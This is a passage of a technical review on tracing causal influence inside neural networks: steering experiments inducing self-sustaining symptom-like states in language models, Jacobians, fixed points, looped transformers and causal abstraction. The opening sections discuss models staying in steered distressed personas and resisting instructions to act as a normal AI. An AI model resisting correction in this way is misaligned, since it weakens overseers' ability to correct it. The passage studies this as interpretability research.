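In the revised version, Lee and colleagues fitted the model only to steps 1–25, so the fit again excluded the steps after steering. They found two self-reinforcing clusters of symptoms, and denser graphs in larger models. The text gives no R² on unseen runs, so it is unclear whether the new equations predict better than the old ones.

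A similar pattern appeared in twelve models, so the first result is unlikely to be a quirk of Gemma-2-27B. The relationship with size has several possible explanations. Larger models might have more internal connections between symptoms. They might be better at using a long prompt, so that each answer depends more on the earlier ones. Or their answers might be less erratic, which would make equally strong connections easier to detect.

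### The loop runs through the prompt

The language model keeps no activations from one step to the next. It reads a prompt, writes an answer and starts afresh with the next prompt. Only text carries over:

answers(t−1) → prompt(t) → activations(t) → answers(t)

Every loop in the fitted graph must therefore pass through the prompt. If anger raises guilt and guilt raises anger, then angry answers in the prompt lead the model to write guiltier answers, which lead it to write angrier answers at the next step.

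Here the earlier answers can influence the later ones, and steering can demonstrate this. In the links that Song and colleagues fitted, by contrast, the architecture ruled out any influence from one feature to the other. But the path from earlier to later answers leads out of the network and back in, so the loop is made up of the network and the task together.

#### What the features measure

The features are not on this path, at least in the first version. According to its pseudocode, the procedure generates an answer, turns the steering off, and then measures the features. The measurement uses the answer, the language model, the autoencoder and the layer number, but not the prompt. On this reading, the model processes the finished answer a second time, and the autoencoder measures the resulting activations.

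Measuring the features after steering, rather than during it, keeps the vector that the experimenter added out of the measurement. But it also means that the answer's text alone determines the value of every feature, so two identical answers get identical values even if only one came from a steered model.

The procedure records each measured value but passes on only the text, so changing the recorded value for anger from 0.2 to 0.9 would not change the next answer. The nodes of the graph are measurements of text, made using the network's activations. One could check how much those activations matter by having people or another language model rate the same answers for anger, guilt and so on. If the ratings gave a similar graph, the graph would not depend on anything specific to layer 10.

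#### Evidence that text is enough

In the first version, Lee and colleagues never steered the answers to the direct questions, so steering could affect them only through the text of earlier answers in the prompt. The anger run fits this, since the model denied all fourteen symptoms with steering but no history, and the first yes came one step later.

Persistence works the same way. After step 50, the previously steered runs and the never-steered runs used the same weights, questions and instructions, and differed only in the text in the prompt. Symptoms still mostly stayed high in the previously steered runs and low in the others. The prompt therefore stores one bit, which the features themselves store in the small tanh network with several equilibria.

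In the revised version, Lee and colleagues ran the resistance test from the text histories alone, so the models' resistance to correction must have come from those histories or from the models' ordinary response to them.

Other researchers have produced similar states without steering. TU Dresden (2026) describes a study that used standardised text prompts to induce anxiety, anger, sadness and four other states in six language models, including GPT-4o, and then reduced these states with mindfulness-based strategies. This also suggests that resistance depends on the correction used, and that four short instructions are a limited test.

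### Other explanations for the links

Even as a description of text, the graph may be wrong about which symptom influences which. The wording of the prompt, the features' overlapping labels and the size of the intervention could each create or strengthen links.

#### The wording of the prompt

In the main experiment of the first version, every prompt included an instruction to express thoughts that the model had not expressed in its previous answers. Lee and colleagues added this to stop the model from repeating itself. But if the previous answers are full of anger, a model can follow the instruction by writing about guilt, fear or hopelessness instead. Some of the spread from one symptom to the others may therefore come from the model following this instruction.

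The questions also name every symptom at every step. Once the prompt contains several answers that begin with "yes", a language model may continue the pattern regardless of the next question. The same tendency would keep the unsteered runs stable, since their prompts are full of denials. Adding questions such as "Do you have a bicycle?" would test this. If the model also starts answering "yes" to those, the features partly measure a habit of agreement.

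A tendency to agree can't explain everything, because after the steering towards anger ended, the model also wrote about despair and loneliness in reply to the general questions, which do not ask for a yes or no. Still, Lee and colleagues describe their results as striking because they did not have to tune the prompts, and that claim needs some qualification given questions and instructions like these.

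#### A shared tone

The symptoms might also rise together because the whole prompt has become more distressed. Suppose that the tone of the text, m, changes slowly, and that two features, x and y, are noisy measurements of it:

m(t) = 0.9·m(t−1) + u

x(t) = m(t) + noise

y(t) = m(t) + noise

If m and both noise terms have variance 1, the best linear prediction of y from the previous step is

y(t) = 0.3·x(t−1) + 0.3·y(t−1)

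and the equation for x is the same with x and y exchanged. A researcher who recorded only x and y would draw arrows in both directions and find a loop, although neither feature influences the other. Both arrows are needed for the best prediction, because two noisy measurements are better than one.

The steering experiments rule out this exact model, because steering one symptom did raise the others. But the results fit a version in which angry answers make the tone more distressed, and the tone then affects every later answer. The arrows from anger to guilt, anxiety and pessimism would be parts of one effect. This would be closer to the older view of mental disorder, in which a common cause produces the symptoms, than to the network theory.

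The two versions make different predictions. If there is a single tone, the effect of symptom i on symptom j should equal the effect of i on the tone multiplied by the effect of the tone on j, so the rows in a table of all the effects would be multiples of each other. The two clusters in the revised version are evidence against a single tone, although two tones could explain them.

#### Overlapping labels

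Overlap between the features can also create arrows. Suppose that catastrophic thinking, c, persists from step to step, and that the anxiety feature picks up half of it:

c(t) = 0.8·c(t−1) + noise

anxiety feature(t) = true anxiety(t) + 0.5·c(t)

Even if true anxiety is random from step to step and independent of catastrophic thinking (c), the anxiety feature depends on 0.4·c(t−1). The algorithm would therefore draw an arrow from catastrophic thinking to anxiety, although neither influences the other. Steering would seem to confirm the arrow, because raising catastrophic thinking raises the anxiety feature.

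Such an error is plausible for anxiety in particular because the training labels overlap. Training a supervised autoencoder only on sentences with a single label would help to estimate the size of the error, as would human ratings of the answers if the raters judged each symptom separately.

#### The size of the push

Steering with a vector half as long as the activation can put a network into states that it never reaches by itself. In the anger run, the general answers soon consisted largely of the sentence "They treat me like a second-class language model!" Such text is an odd basis for studying how one thought leads to another. But the symptoms continued after the steering stopped and appeared in fluent answers, so they were not just a sign of damaged text generation.

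The causal model's switches are either on or off, so it can't predict the effect of steering half as strongly. This matters because a system with a calm and a distressed resting state should have a threshold. The effect of steering below it should fade after the steering ends, while stronger steering should leave the language model in the distressed state. Running the task at many strengths would show whether this threshold exists and whether it is the same for all symptoms.

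### Pattern matching, personas and coherence

Lee and colleagues defend their interpretation against the objections that the model is only matching patterns, playing a persona or keeping its text semantically coherent. The strength of these objections depends largely on whether they offer rival explanations or describe the same process as the theory.

They argue that the behaviour may be a feature of the model's internal processing and not just superficial pattern matching. In their account, a language model learns relations between concepts from human text, including relations between dysfunctional thoughts. When steering activates one such thought, the learned relations lead the model to others. Everything a trained network does depends on what it learned, so this is a fair reply to the objection that learned patterns can't be real computations. But it doesn't show that the computation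 has the structure of the fitted graph.

The persona objection is that steering makes the model write as a distressed character, and that the model then stays in character because its own earlier answers describe one. The story about a stolen voice supports this objection, because it continued after the steering stopped even though none of the 14 features represents a stolen voice. What persisted was therefore more specific than a set of symptom strengths. The failure of the instruction to act as a normal AI does not rule out a persona, even if a model playing a role could be expected to drop it when told to. The prompt still contained the character's answers, so the model had conflicting cues about which role to play.

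Semantic coherence is the explanation closest to what Lee and colleagues propose. A text about despair tends to continue with hopelessness, and a model that predicts text well will reproduce this. Lee and colleagues treat the relations between such concepts as the causal links, so the disagreement is mainly about what the word "psychopathology" adds. If the effects of steering towards a harmless theme, such as sailing, also spread to related themes and persisted after the steering stopped, the same method would detect a non-pathological self-sustaining network.

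In places, Lee and colleagues claim only that, under their question-and-answer design, the model's behaviour and the features follow the causal structure they identified. They call the design a prototype that is very different from the environments in which AI systems work. The experiments support the narrower claim much better than the claim that the language model contains a cyclic SCM.

### Separating the text from the activations

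The symptom features may still carry the influence inside each pass. When the prompt contains an angry answer, the anger direction may become active at those tokens, and later layers may use it to produce a guilty answer. The text would still complete the loop, but the arrow from anger to guilt would correspond to something inside the network. Testing this requires changing the text and the activations separately.

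| Kept the same | Changed | Result that would support the features |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a calm history | Add the anger direction while the model reads it | The next answers express more guilt |
| The text of an angry history | Remove the anger direction while the model reads it | The next answers express less guilt |
| The absence of steering | Replace a calm history with angry answers from another source | None, because this tests only whether text is enough |

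The most direct test of an arrow in the causal model is to add the direction to the activations while the language model reads a calm history. In the main experiment, steering also changed the text in later prompts, but here the text stays the same and only the activations change. The experimenter should stop steering before the model starts writing, so that steering does not act directly on the answer. Steering in a random direction of the same length would show how much of the effect any disturbance of that size produces.

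Removing the direction from an angry history tests whether the feature is necessary. If guilt still spreads just as strongly, the text must influence the answers in some other way. A partial effect would be harder to interpret, since a direction learned from overlapping labels may also encode anxiety or tone.

To test whether steering left anything special in the text, the experimenter could use angry answers written by a person or a different language model instead. If the symptoms then spread and persist just as they did after steering, the process does not depend on the supervised autoencoder or the push, though both are useful for starting it.

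## How is causal influence traced inside a recurrent network whose weights are known?

The loop in a recurrent network runs through the network's own state, whereas the loop that Lee and colleagues studied ran through text outside the language model. Anyone with the recurrent network's weights can calculate how much one unit affects another a step later, but the answer depends on the network's current state.

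### Small changes and the Jacobian

A simple recurrent network updates its state by

h(t+1) = φ(W·h(t) + U·x(t))

Here h(t) is the list of the units' activations at step t, x(t) is the input, W and U are fixed weights, and φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh that acts on each unit separately. Let aᵢ(t) be the total input to unit i, that is, the i-th entry of W·h(t) + U·x(t). If an experimenter changes unit j slightly at step t and leaves all other units alone, aᵢ changes by Wᵢⱼ times as much. Unit i then passes on this change multiplied by the slope of φ at aᵢ:

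Jᵢⱼ(t) = φ′(aᵢ(t)) · Wᵢⱼ

These numbers together form a table J(t), called the Jacobian. Each entry is the effect of a small intervention in the unrolled graph. Hidden common causes can't distort the Jacobian because it comes from the weights, not from correlations in recordings.

For a tanh unit with total input a, the slope is 1 − tanh²(a). The slope is 1 when a is 0 but only about 0.07 when a is 2, where an incoming weight of 1 has an effective weight of about 0.07. A graph drawn from W would show a strong arrow for that connection even though it currently has almost no influence. With ReLU units, a weight has its full effect when the receiving unit is active and no effect when it is inactive.

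Influence over two steps goes through intermediate units. Unit j changes unit m, which changes unit i, so one multiplies the two entries and adds up the results for every m. This is ordinary matrix multiplication, and over k steps the influence is

J(t+k−1) · … · J(t+1) · J(t)

Each entry of the product sums over every path of k arrows from one unit to the other. An entry of 0 can mean that there is no such path or that several paths cancel.

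In the earlier network with x = tanh(2y) and y = tanh(2x), the state determines whether the loop amplifies or shrinks a small change. When both features are near 0, each arrow has its full strength of 2, so a small change to x comes back to x two steps later four times as large. When both features are at 0.96, each arrow has a strength of only 0.17, and the change comes back at 3% of its original size.

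The Jacobian is reliable only for small changes. If the total input of a tanh unit is lowered from 2 to −1, the slope at 2 predicts that the output will fall by 0.21, but it falls by 1.73. Ablation (disabling a unit) and steering often make changes of this size. The product of Jacobians also holds the inputs fixed, so it leaves out any influence the network has on its own later inputs. It is hard to interpret because it has a million entries per step for a network of 1,000 units.

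### States that barely change

An older method looks for states in which the network hardly moves. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, define a function q that measures speed. For the network above, it is

q(h) = ½ · |φ(W·h + U·x) − h|²

with the input x held constant. If q is 0, the state is an equilibrium, which this literature calls a fixed point. If q is small but not 0, it is a slow point. A computer minimises q many times, starting from states that the network visits during its task. This search also finds unstable fixed points, which one would miss by running the network and waiting for it to settle.

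Near a fixed point, the Jacobian J is almost the same at every step, so the influence over k steps is approximately J^k. Disturbances can shrink in some directions and grow in others. In the two-feature tanh network with half-size updates, a small difference between x and y near the fixed point at 0 halves and changes sign at every step, while a small sum of x and y grows by a factor of 1.5. This fixed point is therefore a saddle, with one stable and one unstable direction. It lies on the border between the states that end at 0.96 and those that end at −0.96.

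Sussillo and Barak found saddles with this role in a trained network of 1,000 units. The network had to remember three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by the last pulse at the matching input. The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable and corresponded to the eight possible memories. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction.

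One experiment varied the size of an input pulse to test whether the network uses a saddle to switch memories. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, and a large enough pulse moved it on to the other memory. This is good causal evidence about the input, and it locates the tipping point between the two memories, but it does not identify the units that push the state past that point.

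The method can also help explain oscillations. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, and found one fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. Each fixed point had two unstable directions, in which the linear approximation rotated. The rotation speed agreed well with the wave's frequency, even though the network's actual states were far from the fixed point.

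Fixed points connect the weights to the causal models with loops in the earlier sections. Suppose that someone adds a small constant push e to the state after every update. At a stable fixed point, the network comes to rest at a new state that differs from the old one by

(I − J)⁻¹e

Hyttinen and colleagues use the same formula, with their table of direct effects B in place of J. The Jacobian at a stable fixed point therefore gives a linear SCM with loops, without any experiments to estimate it. But this SCM is valid only for small pushes around that fixed point, and a network with eight memories has eight such points, each with its own SCM.

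*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) justifies linearising by the Hartman–Grobman theorem. Close to a fixed point, a network behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, provided that every small disturbance there either grows or shrinks. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) stresses that the region where one such approximation holds cannot contain a second isolated fixed point or a periodic orbit. A single approximation therefore can't describe an entire switch between two memories.

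The same paper objects that researchers choose the speed limit for slow points subjectively. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) at least ties the limit to its purpose, linear approximation, by looking for points where the state's own drift is much smaller than the changes the approximation describes.

### Influence that changes during a task

A network can need a unit to store information but not to produce its answer. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, an ICML 2026 paper, combines two tools to find such changes. Windowed ablation disables units for a limited number of time steps to test whether the task depends on them then. Jacobians along the network's trajectory then give the strength of the connections between units as the task proceeds.

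The result of an ablation can depend on how long it lasts. Suppose the two-feature tanh network with half-size updates is again at rest with both features at 0.96. If x is set to 0 for one step, y restores it and the memory survives. If x is held at 0 for ten steps, y halves at each step and falls to about 0.001, so even slight noise then determines which memory returns. The network therefore appears to need x only when the ablation is long.

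*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, tests the method on two tasks with known mechanisms. One uses a ring attractor, a network whose units form a circle with a bump of activity at one place on it. The method recovered the circuits for stationary, traveling and jumping bumps. In the other task, a network infers the hidden state of a process that switches between states at random. The selected circuits inferred the state as well as the whole network did, including under noise.

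The second result is weaker than the first because it shows only that the selected units are enough for the task. The full network might also rely on others. The 2026 paper reports that the method recovers circuits with high precision and is more robust than choosing units by correlation. High precision, in the usual technical sense, means that few of the selected units are wrong, so the method could still miss many of the right ones.

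The earlier version also studies a memory task in which a context cue controls what the network should store. Each unit in this network could excite others or inhibit them, but not both. Excitatory connections dominated the circuit that held the memory, and inhibitory units also took part in switching it. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same and a separate gating circuit reorganised. A single graph for the whole task would hide this, because it would average the connections before, during and after the change.

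For the 2026 paper, the researchers trained anatomically constrained networks on mouse recordings from the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. The method attributed the processing of unexpected images partly to VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. It also suggested that the timing of VIP activity drives the network's prediction error, the signal that an image differs from the images before it.

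These causal findings apply to the trained networks and may not hold in mice. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested whether recurrent networks fitted to neural recordings could predict what happened when experimenters used light to switch neurons on or off. Generic networks predicted this poorly, but some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory units, improved the predictions. The anatomical constraints in the Allen networks may therefore help them predict effects in mice, but only interventions in mice can confirm the role of the VIP cells.

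### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fit a small graph with arrows between concepts, then check it against the weights and by intervention. Neither the Jacobian, which has an entry for every pair of units, nor a fixed-point analysis, which describes how the whole state moves, gives such a graph.

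The network performed a task that researchers have also given to monkeys. A cue specifies whether colour or motion matters, and then a stimulus with both appears. If colour matters, the correct answer is "right" for red and "left" for green. If motion matters, the correct answer is the direction of motion. The network had 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, and most responded to a mixture of colour, motion and context.

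The small circuit has eight nodes: two for context, two for colour, two for motion and two for the choice. If c is the list of node activities, the model is

activity of the large network ≈ Q·c

rate of change of c = −c + ReLU(w·c + w_in·u)

output = w_out·c

where u is the task input. Each column of Q is a pattern of activity across the 50 units that represents one node, and the columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The matrix w contains the arrows between nodes and can include loops, all of which run through time. Langdon and Engel adjust Q and the three weight matrices until the model reproduces both the activity of the large network and its answers.

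On test data, the fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity. Colour and motion nodes excited the matching choice nodes. The context nodes inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature, so the motion context inhibited the colour nodes and the colour context inhibited the motion nodes.

#### Checking the circuit against the weights

A good fit to the activity does not guarantee the right mechanism, as Langdon and Engel point out. Their first check uses the large network's weights W. If the small circuit is exactly right and all units are active, then

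QᵀWQ = w

where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns exchanged. The left side measures how strongly W connects the pattern for one node to the pattern for another. The fit never used W, so a match is informative, and the correlation between the two sides was 0.89.

The equation also translates a change in the small circuit into a change in the large one. To change the arrow from node j to node i by δ, one adds

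δ · qᵢ · qⱼᵀ

to W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are columns of Q. The added weights detect how active pattern j is and feed δ times that amount into pattern i. This can alter all 2,500 weights a little, but because the columns of Q are perpendicular, it changes only one entry of QᵀWQ.

Langdon and Engel made two such changes. First they weakened the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes. As the circuit predicted, colour then influenced the large network's answers when only motion mattered. Next they weakened the arrow from red to the "right" choice, and the large network answered "right" less often in the colour context, again as predicted.

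In SCM terms, these interventions change a coefficient in an equation instead of replacing the equation with a constant. They are strong evidence for the two kinds of arrow that Langdon and Engel weakened. However, the agreement is only in direction and general shape, and Langdon and Engel did not test every arrow this way.

#### Information that the network does not use

The choice of pattern matters because a network's activity can contain information that has little effect on its choices. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the strength of the motion from the network's activity. The decoder worked even in the colour context, which seems to contradict the finding that the network suppresses irrelevant motion. But pushing the activity along the decoder's direction hardly changed the network's answers, while an equally large push along the circuit's motion direction clearly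 shifted them.

In graphs of language model features, too, a feature that predicts a concept well may have no influence on what the model does with that concept.

#### Other networks and monkeys

To test whether the circuit was specific to one network, Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks on the task and fitted 100 circuits to each. The ten best fits for the same network were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98 between their connections. Circuits from different networks varied about four times as much and formed three groups, but in all of them the context suppressed irrelevant information. When Langdon and Engel shuffled the activity between kinds of trial but left the task intact, the fitted circuits varied much more. The agreement between fits therefore came from the network's activity and not only from the demands of the task.

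Fitting the circuit to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys again showed suppression of irrelevant information, which was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. But the eight patterns accounted for only 11% and 7% of the total variance in the monkeys' neural activity, while the eight leading patterns of activity in the trained network accounted for 97.9%. No one intervened on the monkeys' neurons, so this evidence is correlational.

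The method requires the researcher to choose the nodes. Langdon and Engel tied each one to a known input or output of the task, which makes the graph easy to read but would be difficult for a language model with no short list of inputs and outputs. But the resulting circuit can explain what makes the network's state change. Fixed-point analyses of networks trained on a similar task had identified a mechanism that seemed to need no suppression. Langdon and Engel found the same mechanism in their own networks and concluded that it is a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit.

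### Orbits in the hidden states of trained agents

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies recurrent policies, networks that choose an agent's actions from what it has observed so far. In one task, the agent navigates a 10 × 10 maze but sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. In others, it plays simple video games. Whenever the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it learned on earlier attempts.

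Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced a closed curve, returning to almost exactly the same values on each attempt. This happened in three types of recurrent network and under two training methods. To test stability, Li and colleagues compared runs that differed by a tiny disturbance. The difference shrank over 1,000 steps in trained networks but grew in networks with random weights. The curve is therefore a stable periodic orbit. This is a different sense of "cyclic" from the one used for causal graphs, where it means a loop between features.

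They trace the orbits to the repetition in the task. An agent that follows the same route again and again makes the same observations in the same order, so its input is periodic. They prove that if every update brings different states closer together, a periodic input drives the network into a single periodic orbit. A network with one unit illustrates this:

h(t+1) = w·h(t) + x(t)

If the input x alternates between 1 and 0 and w is 0.5, the unit eventually alternates between 1.33 and 0.67. If w is 0, the unit alternates between 1 and 0, so it has a periodic orbit even without recurrence.

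Nor does an orbit determine which features drive which. Suppose that the input u alternates between 1 and 0, and compare two networks:

- in the first, x(t+1) = u(t) and y(t+1) = x(t);
- in the second, x(t+1) = u(t) and y(t+1) = 1 − u(t).

After the first few steps, x and y take exactly the same values in both networks, but x drives y only in the first. If an experimenter sets x to 0.5 for one step, y changes at the next step in the first network but not in the second.

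Li and colleagues argue that their orbits don't simply reflect the input. They started a network from 100,000 random states and repeatedly fed it the observations from one successful route. Many of the resulting orbits were stable but produced the wrong actions, which in a real maze would have led to different observations. They call these "ghost orbits". Only a minority produced the actions that would sustain the orbit, and networks with random weights had none.

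This is convincing evidence that training matched the network to its environment. It also means the loop that sustains the orbit runs from the hidden state to an action, then to the maze, and back through the next observation. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, a graph of the network alone would leave out part of the loop.

When Li and colleagues randomly pushed the entire hidden state, most agents returned to their orbit, although they took much longer in two games with many moving enemies or fish. In another experiment, they set the directions in the hidden state that correlated best with the agent's behaviour to their values from a successful orbit, and randomised the rest. The agents then found the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomising only the chosen directions removed the advantage. So these directions carry the agent's knowledge of the route, but the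 experiment does not isolate the effect of each direction on the others.

Li and colleagues calculated the Jacobian at 50 points along one orbit, but used only its eigenvalues, to check that disturbances shrink. Its individual entries describe how units influence each other at each point, which is the information needed for a causal graph. Ablations could also help. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, also found orbits in recurrent networks, and identified the neurons that drive the movement by disabling and strengthening them.

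### Transformers that reuse a block

For looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times, equilibrium equations are useful only if the state settles.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models on 256 school mathematics problems and compared the state after each repetition with the state after 128 repetitions. The states of Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting.

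In the models that settled, each layer of the block had its own fixed point, so the state passed through the same series of points in every repetition. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point. Recording the state only once per repetition would show an ordinary equilibrium. The cycle comes from the order of the layers and would appear even if no two features influenced each other.

Whether a model settles depends partly on input injection, which means feeding the original input into the block again at every repetition. Ignoring the non-linear part of the block, the update is

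state(r+1) = A·state(r) + B·input

where r counts the repetitions. This settles if repeated multiplication by A shrinks every disturbance, that is, if the largest absolute value of A's eigenvalues is below 1. Without input injection, A leaves the state unchanged and the value is exactly 1. In three converted models with input injection it was between 0.45 and 0.52. The explanation is only partial, because the non-linear part can also amplify disturbances. In tests with random weights, Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps, which rescale the activations, was unstable even with input injection.

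#### Does a growing state count as settled?

The answer can depend on what one measures. In some looped transformers, the residual stream grows longer with every repetition while its direction changes less each time. Blayney and colleagues call this an illusion of convergence, because each new contribution becomes small relative to the growing total. For example, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to one of length 100 turns it by only 0.6 degrees.

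*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) takes the opposite view of a similar case. In the models it studies, every layer and the final output rescale the state before using it, so only the state's direction affects them, not its length. The paper argues that the state does converge, because its direction does. Judging convergence this way seems right for predicting the effects of an intervention. But length still matters when an experimenter adds a vector of fixed size, because the same vector changes the direction of a longer state less.

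Even a small change in direction can affect a model's predictions. The same paper found that a model trained with two repetitions kept changing its predictions slightly in the fourth to sixth repetitions, although the direction had almost stopped moving. The extra repetitions moved the state steadily towards a region that the output layer had never encountered in training.

#### Orbits, and tokens that settle at different times

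*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, reports that many tokens settle at a fixed point but some follow complicated orbits. The orbits often occur at words such as "makes" and "thinks" that shape the structure of the answer. Blayney and colleagues, however, report that the vast majority of tokens settle.

Tokens also settle at different speeds. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that a token's position in the text correlates only weakly (0.14) with how many repetitions it needs in Huginn. A later token can settle before an earlier one, even though it can draw on the earlier one through attention. This suggests that the remaining changes in the earlier token have little influence on the later one. One could check this with the Jacobian.

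It is unclear what the orbits do. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that they could be part of the computation, or just a disturbance that dies away slowly after the rest of the state has settled. It also cites work in which looped transformers with the same design, training objective and performance settled into different kinds of motion. Inferring a mechanism from the shape of the path is therefore risky.

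#### Intervening in a single repetition

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) intervenes on the activations by removing the direction for a concept, then counts how many previously correct answers stay correct. It tests the looped models Ouro and Huginn, as well as Qwen, an ordinary transformer.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept in the question | 72% | 71% | 61% |
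| An unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |

The second row shows that the effect depends on the concept, not on disturbing the activations in general. In Ouro, removing the concept from the question only during the second repetition changed none of the answers, because the later repetitions recomputed it. In Huginn, 17 of 28 answers were still correct whether the concept was removed throughout or only in the last stretch of repetitions.

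Only an unrolled graph, with a separate node for the concept in each repetition, can represent how the concept's influence differs between repetitions. Testing only the second repetition of Ouro would wrongly suggest that the concept has no influence on the answer.

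## How is a proposed causal model tested by intervening on the network?

Langdon and Engel fitted a small circuit to a recurrent network, then changed the network in ways that corresponded to two of the circuit's arrows and checked the result. Causal abstraction generalizes this check. The researcher writes down a small causal model of how the network might solve its task, chooses which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and makes matching changes to the model and the network. If the model correctly predicts the result of every such change, it is a causal abstraction of the network.

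### Matching changes in two models

The link between the two models is called an alignment. It assigns a part of the network to each variable of the small model, along with a rule that translates the activations of that part into a value of the variable. The small model passes the test if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the small model.

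Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

The network's answer is "true" if its output is above 0, and it gets all four possible inputs right. The proposed small model has one variable that copies p, another that copies q, and an answer that is true if both copies are true. The obvious alignment matches h1 with the copy of p and h2 with the copy of q.

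The usual way to test an alignment is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with their values on another input, the source. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). In the small model, swapping the copy of p makes it true, so the answer becomes true. In the network, h1 changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94. The output is −0.26, so the answer is still false. The two answers differ, so this alignment is wrong about how the network computes the function, even though the network computes the right one.

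Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the small model predicts. This score can be high even when the alignment is wrong, as it is for h1 in the tiny network, where swaps give the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, or 94%. Even a part with no influence on the output would score 12 out of 16, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. The score therefore needs to be compared with the one the network would get without any swap.

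### Distributed alignment search

The tiny network contains a copy of p in a combination of the two units. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that exactly equal x1 and x2, and swaps along these coordinates always have the predicted effect.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. For a single direction of length 1, the swap is

new state = base state + (strength in source − strength in base) × direction

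and several perpendicular directions can share one variable. The search starts from arbitrary directions and adjusts them until the network's answers after swaps match those of the small model as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested causal models by intervening on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs have the same relation. The answer is true for A A B B, where the objects match within both pairs, and for A B C D, where they match in neither, but false for A B C C, where they match only in the second. They compared three hypotheses about what the first layer represents.

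| Variables in the small model | Best score with DAS | Best score with groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 73% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 99% | 64% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 50% |

The low score in the last row matters as much as the high ones because it shows that the search could not make every hypothesis succeed. However, each score is the best of three runs and was measured on the same swaps that the search trained on.

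A perfect score can also be misleading. In a second experiment, BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that scored 100% for the variable "the first word implies the second". A further search within those directions isolated the identity of a single word with up to 98% accuracy. The directions stored the two words separately, and replacing both with words from another input also replaces any relation between them. For the four-object network, the same kind of search stayed near chance, so that network did seem to represent whether the pair matched.

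Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They regard this as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. These results are also a reason to report the score of an untrained network of the same size as the trained one.

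#### Choosing between two methods of adding

Swaps are most informative when two plausible causal models predict different results. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" They call months a cyclic concept because the sequence repeats, which is unrelated to loops in a causal graph. Llama might move around a circle of twelve months, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

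Researchers swapped activations between month questions and ordinary sums, using directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS). With activations from "6+8=", a month question tended to produce "February". With activations from a question about August, an addition prompt produced 14. The circle model can't explain the 14, because 14 and 2 are the same point on a circle of twelve. Similarly, month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their activations led to different numbers when swapped into addition prompts.

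The swaps from months to sums succeeded in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100 as successes. On month questions that the model answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the swap still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often done the addition and then failed to convert the result to a month.

### A recurrent network that counts brackets

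In a recurrent network, a swap at one step can change everything that follows, so a single swap tests many predictions. Imagine a network that reads a letter and then a series of brackets. After each bracket, it reports whether all brackets are closed, and at the end it repeats the letter. The proposed small model is

count(t+1) = count(t) + 1 if the next bracket opens, or count(t) − 1 if it closes

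letter(t+1) = letter(t)

The base run begins with A and five opening brackets, so its count is 5. The source run begins with B and two opening brackets, so its count is 2. The experimenter copies only the count directions from the source state into the base state, and the base run then continues with four more brackets.

| Next bracket | ) | ) | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count without the swap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
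| Count after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted report after the swap | open | closed | open | closed |

The small model also predicts that the network will output A at the end. If it outputs B, the chosen directions encode the letter as well as the count. If the reports match the small model's predictions at first but drift back to those of the unswapped run, the network probably stores another copy of the count elsewhere.

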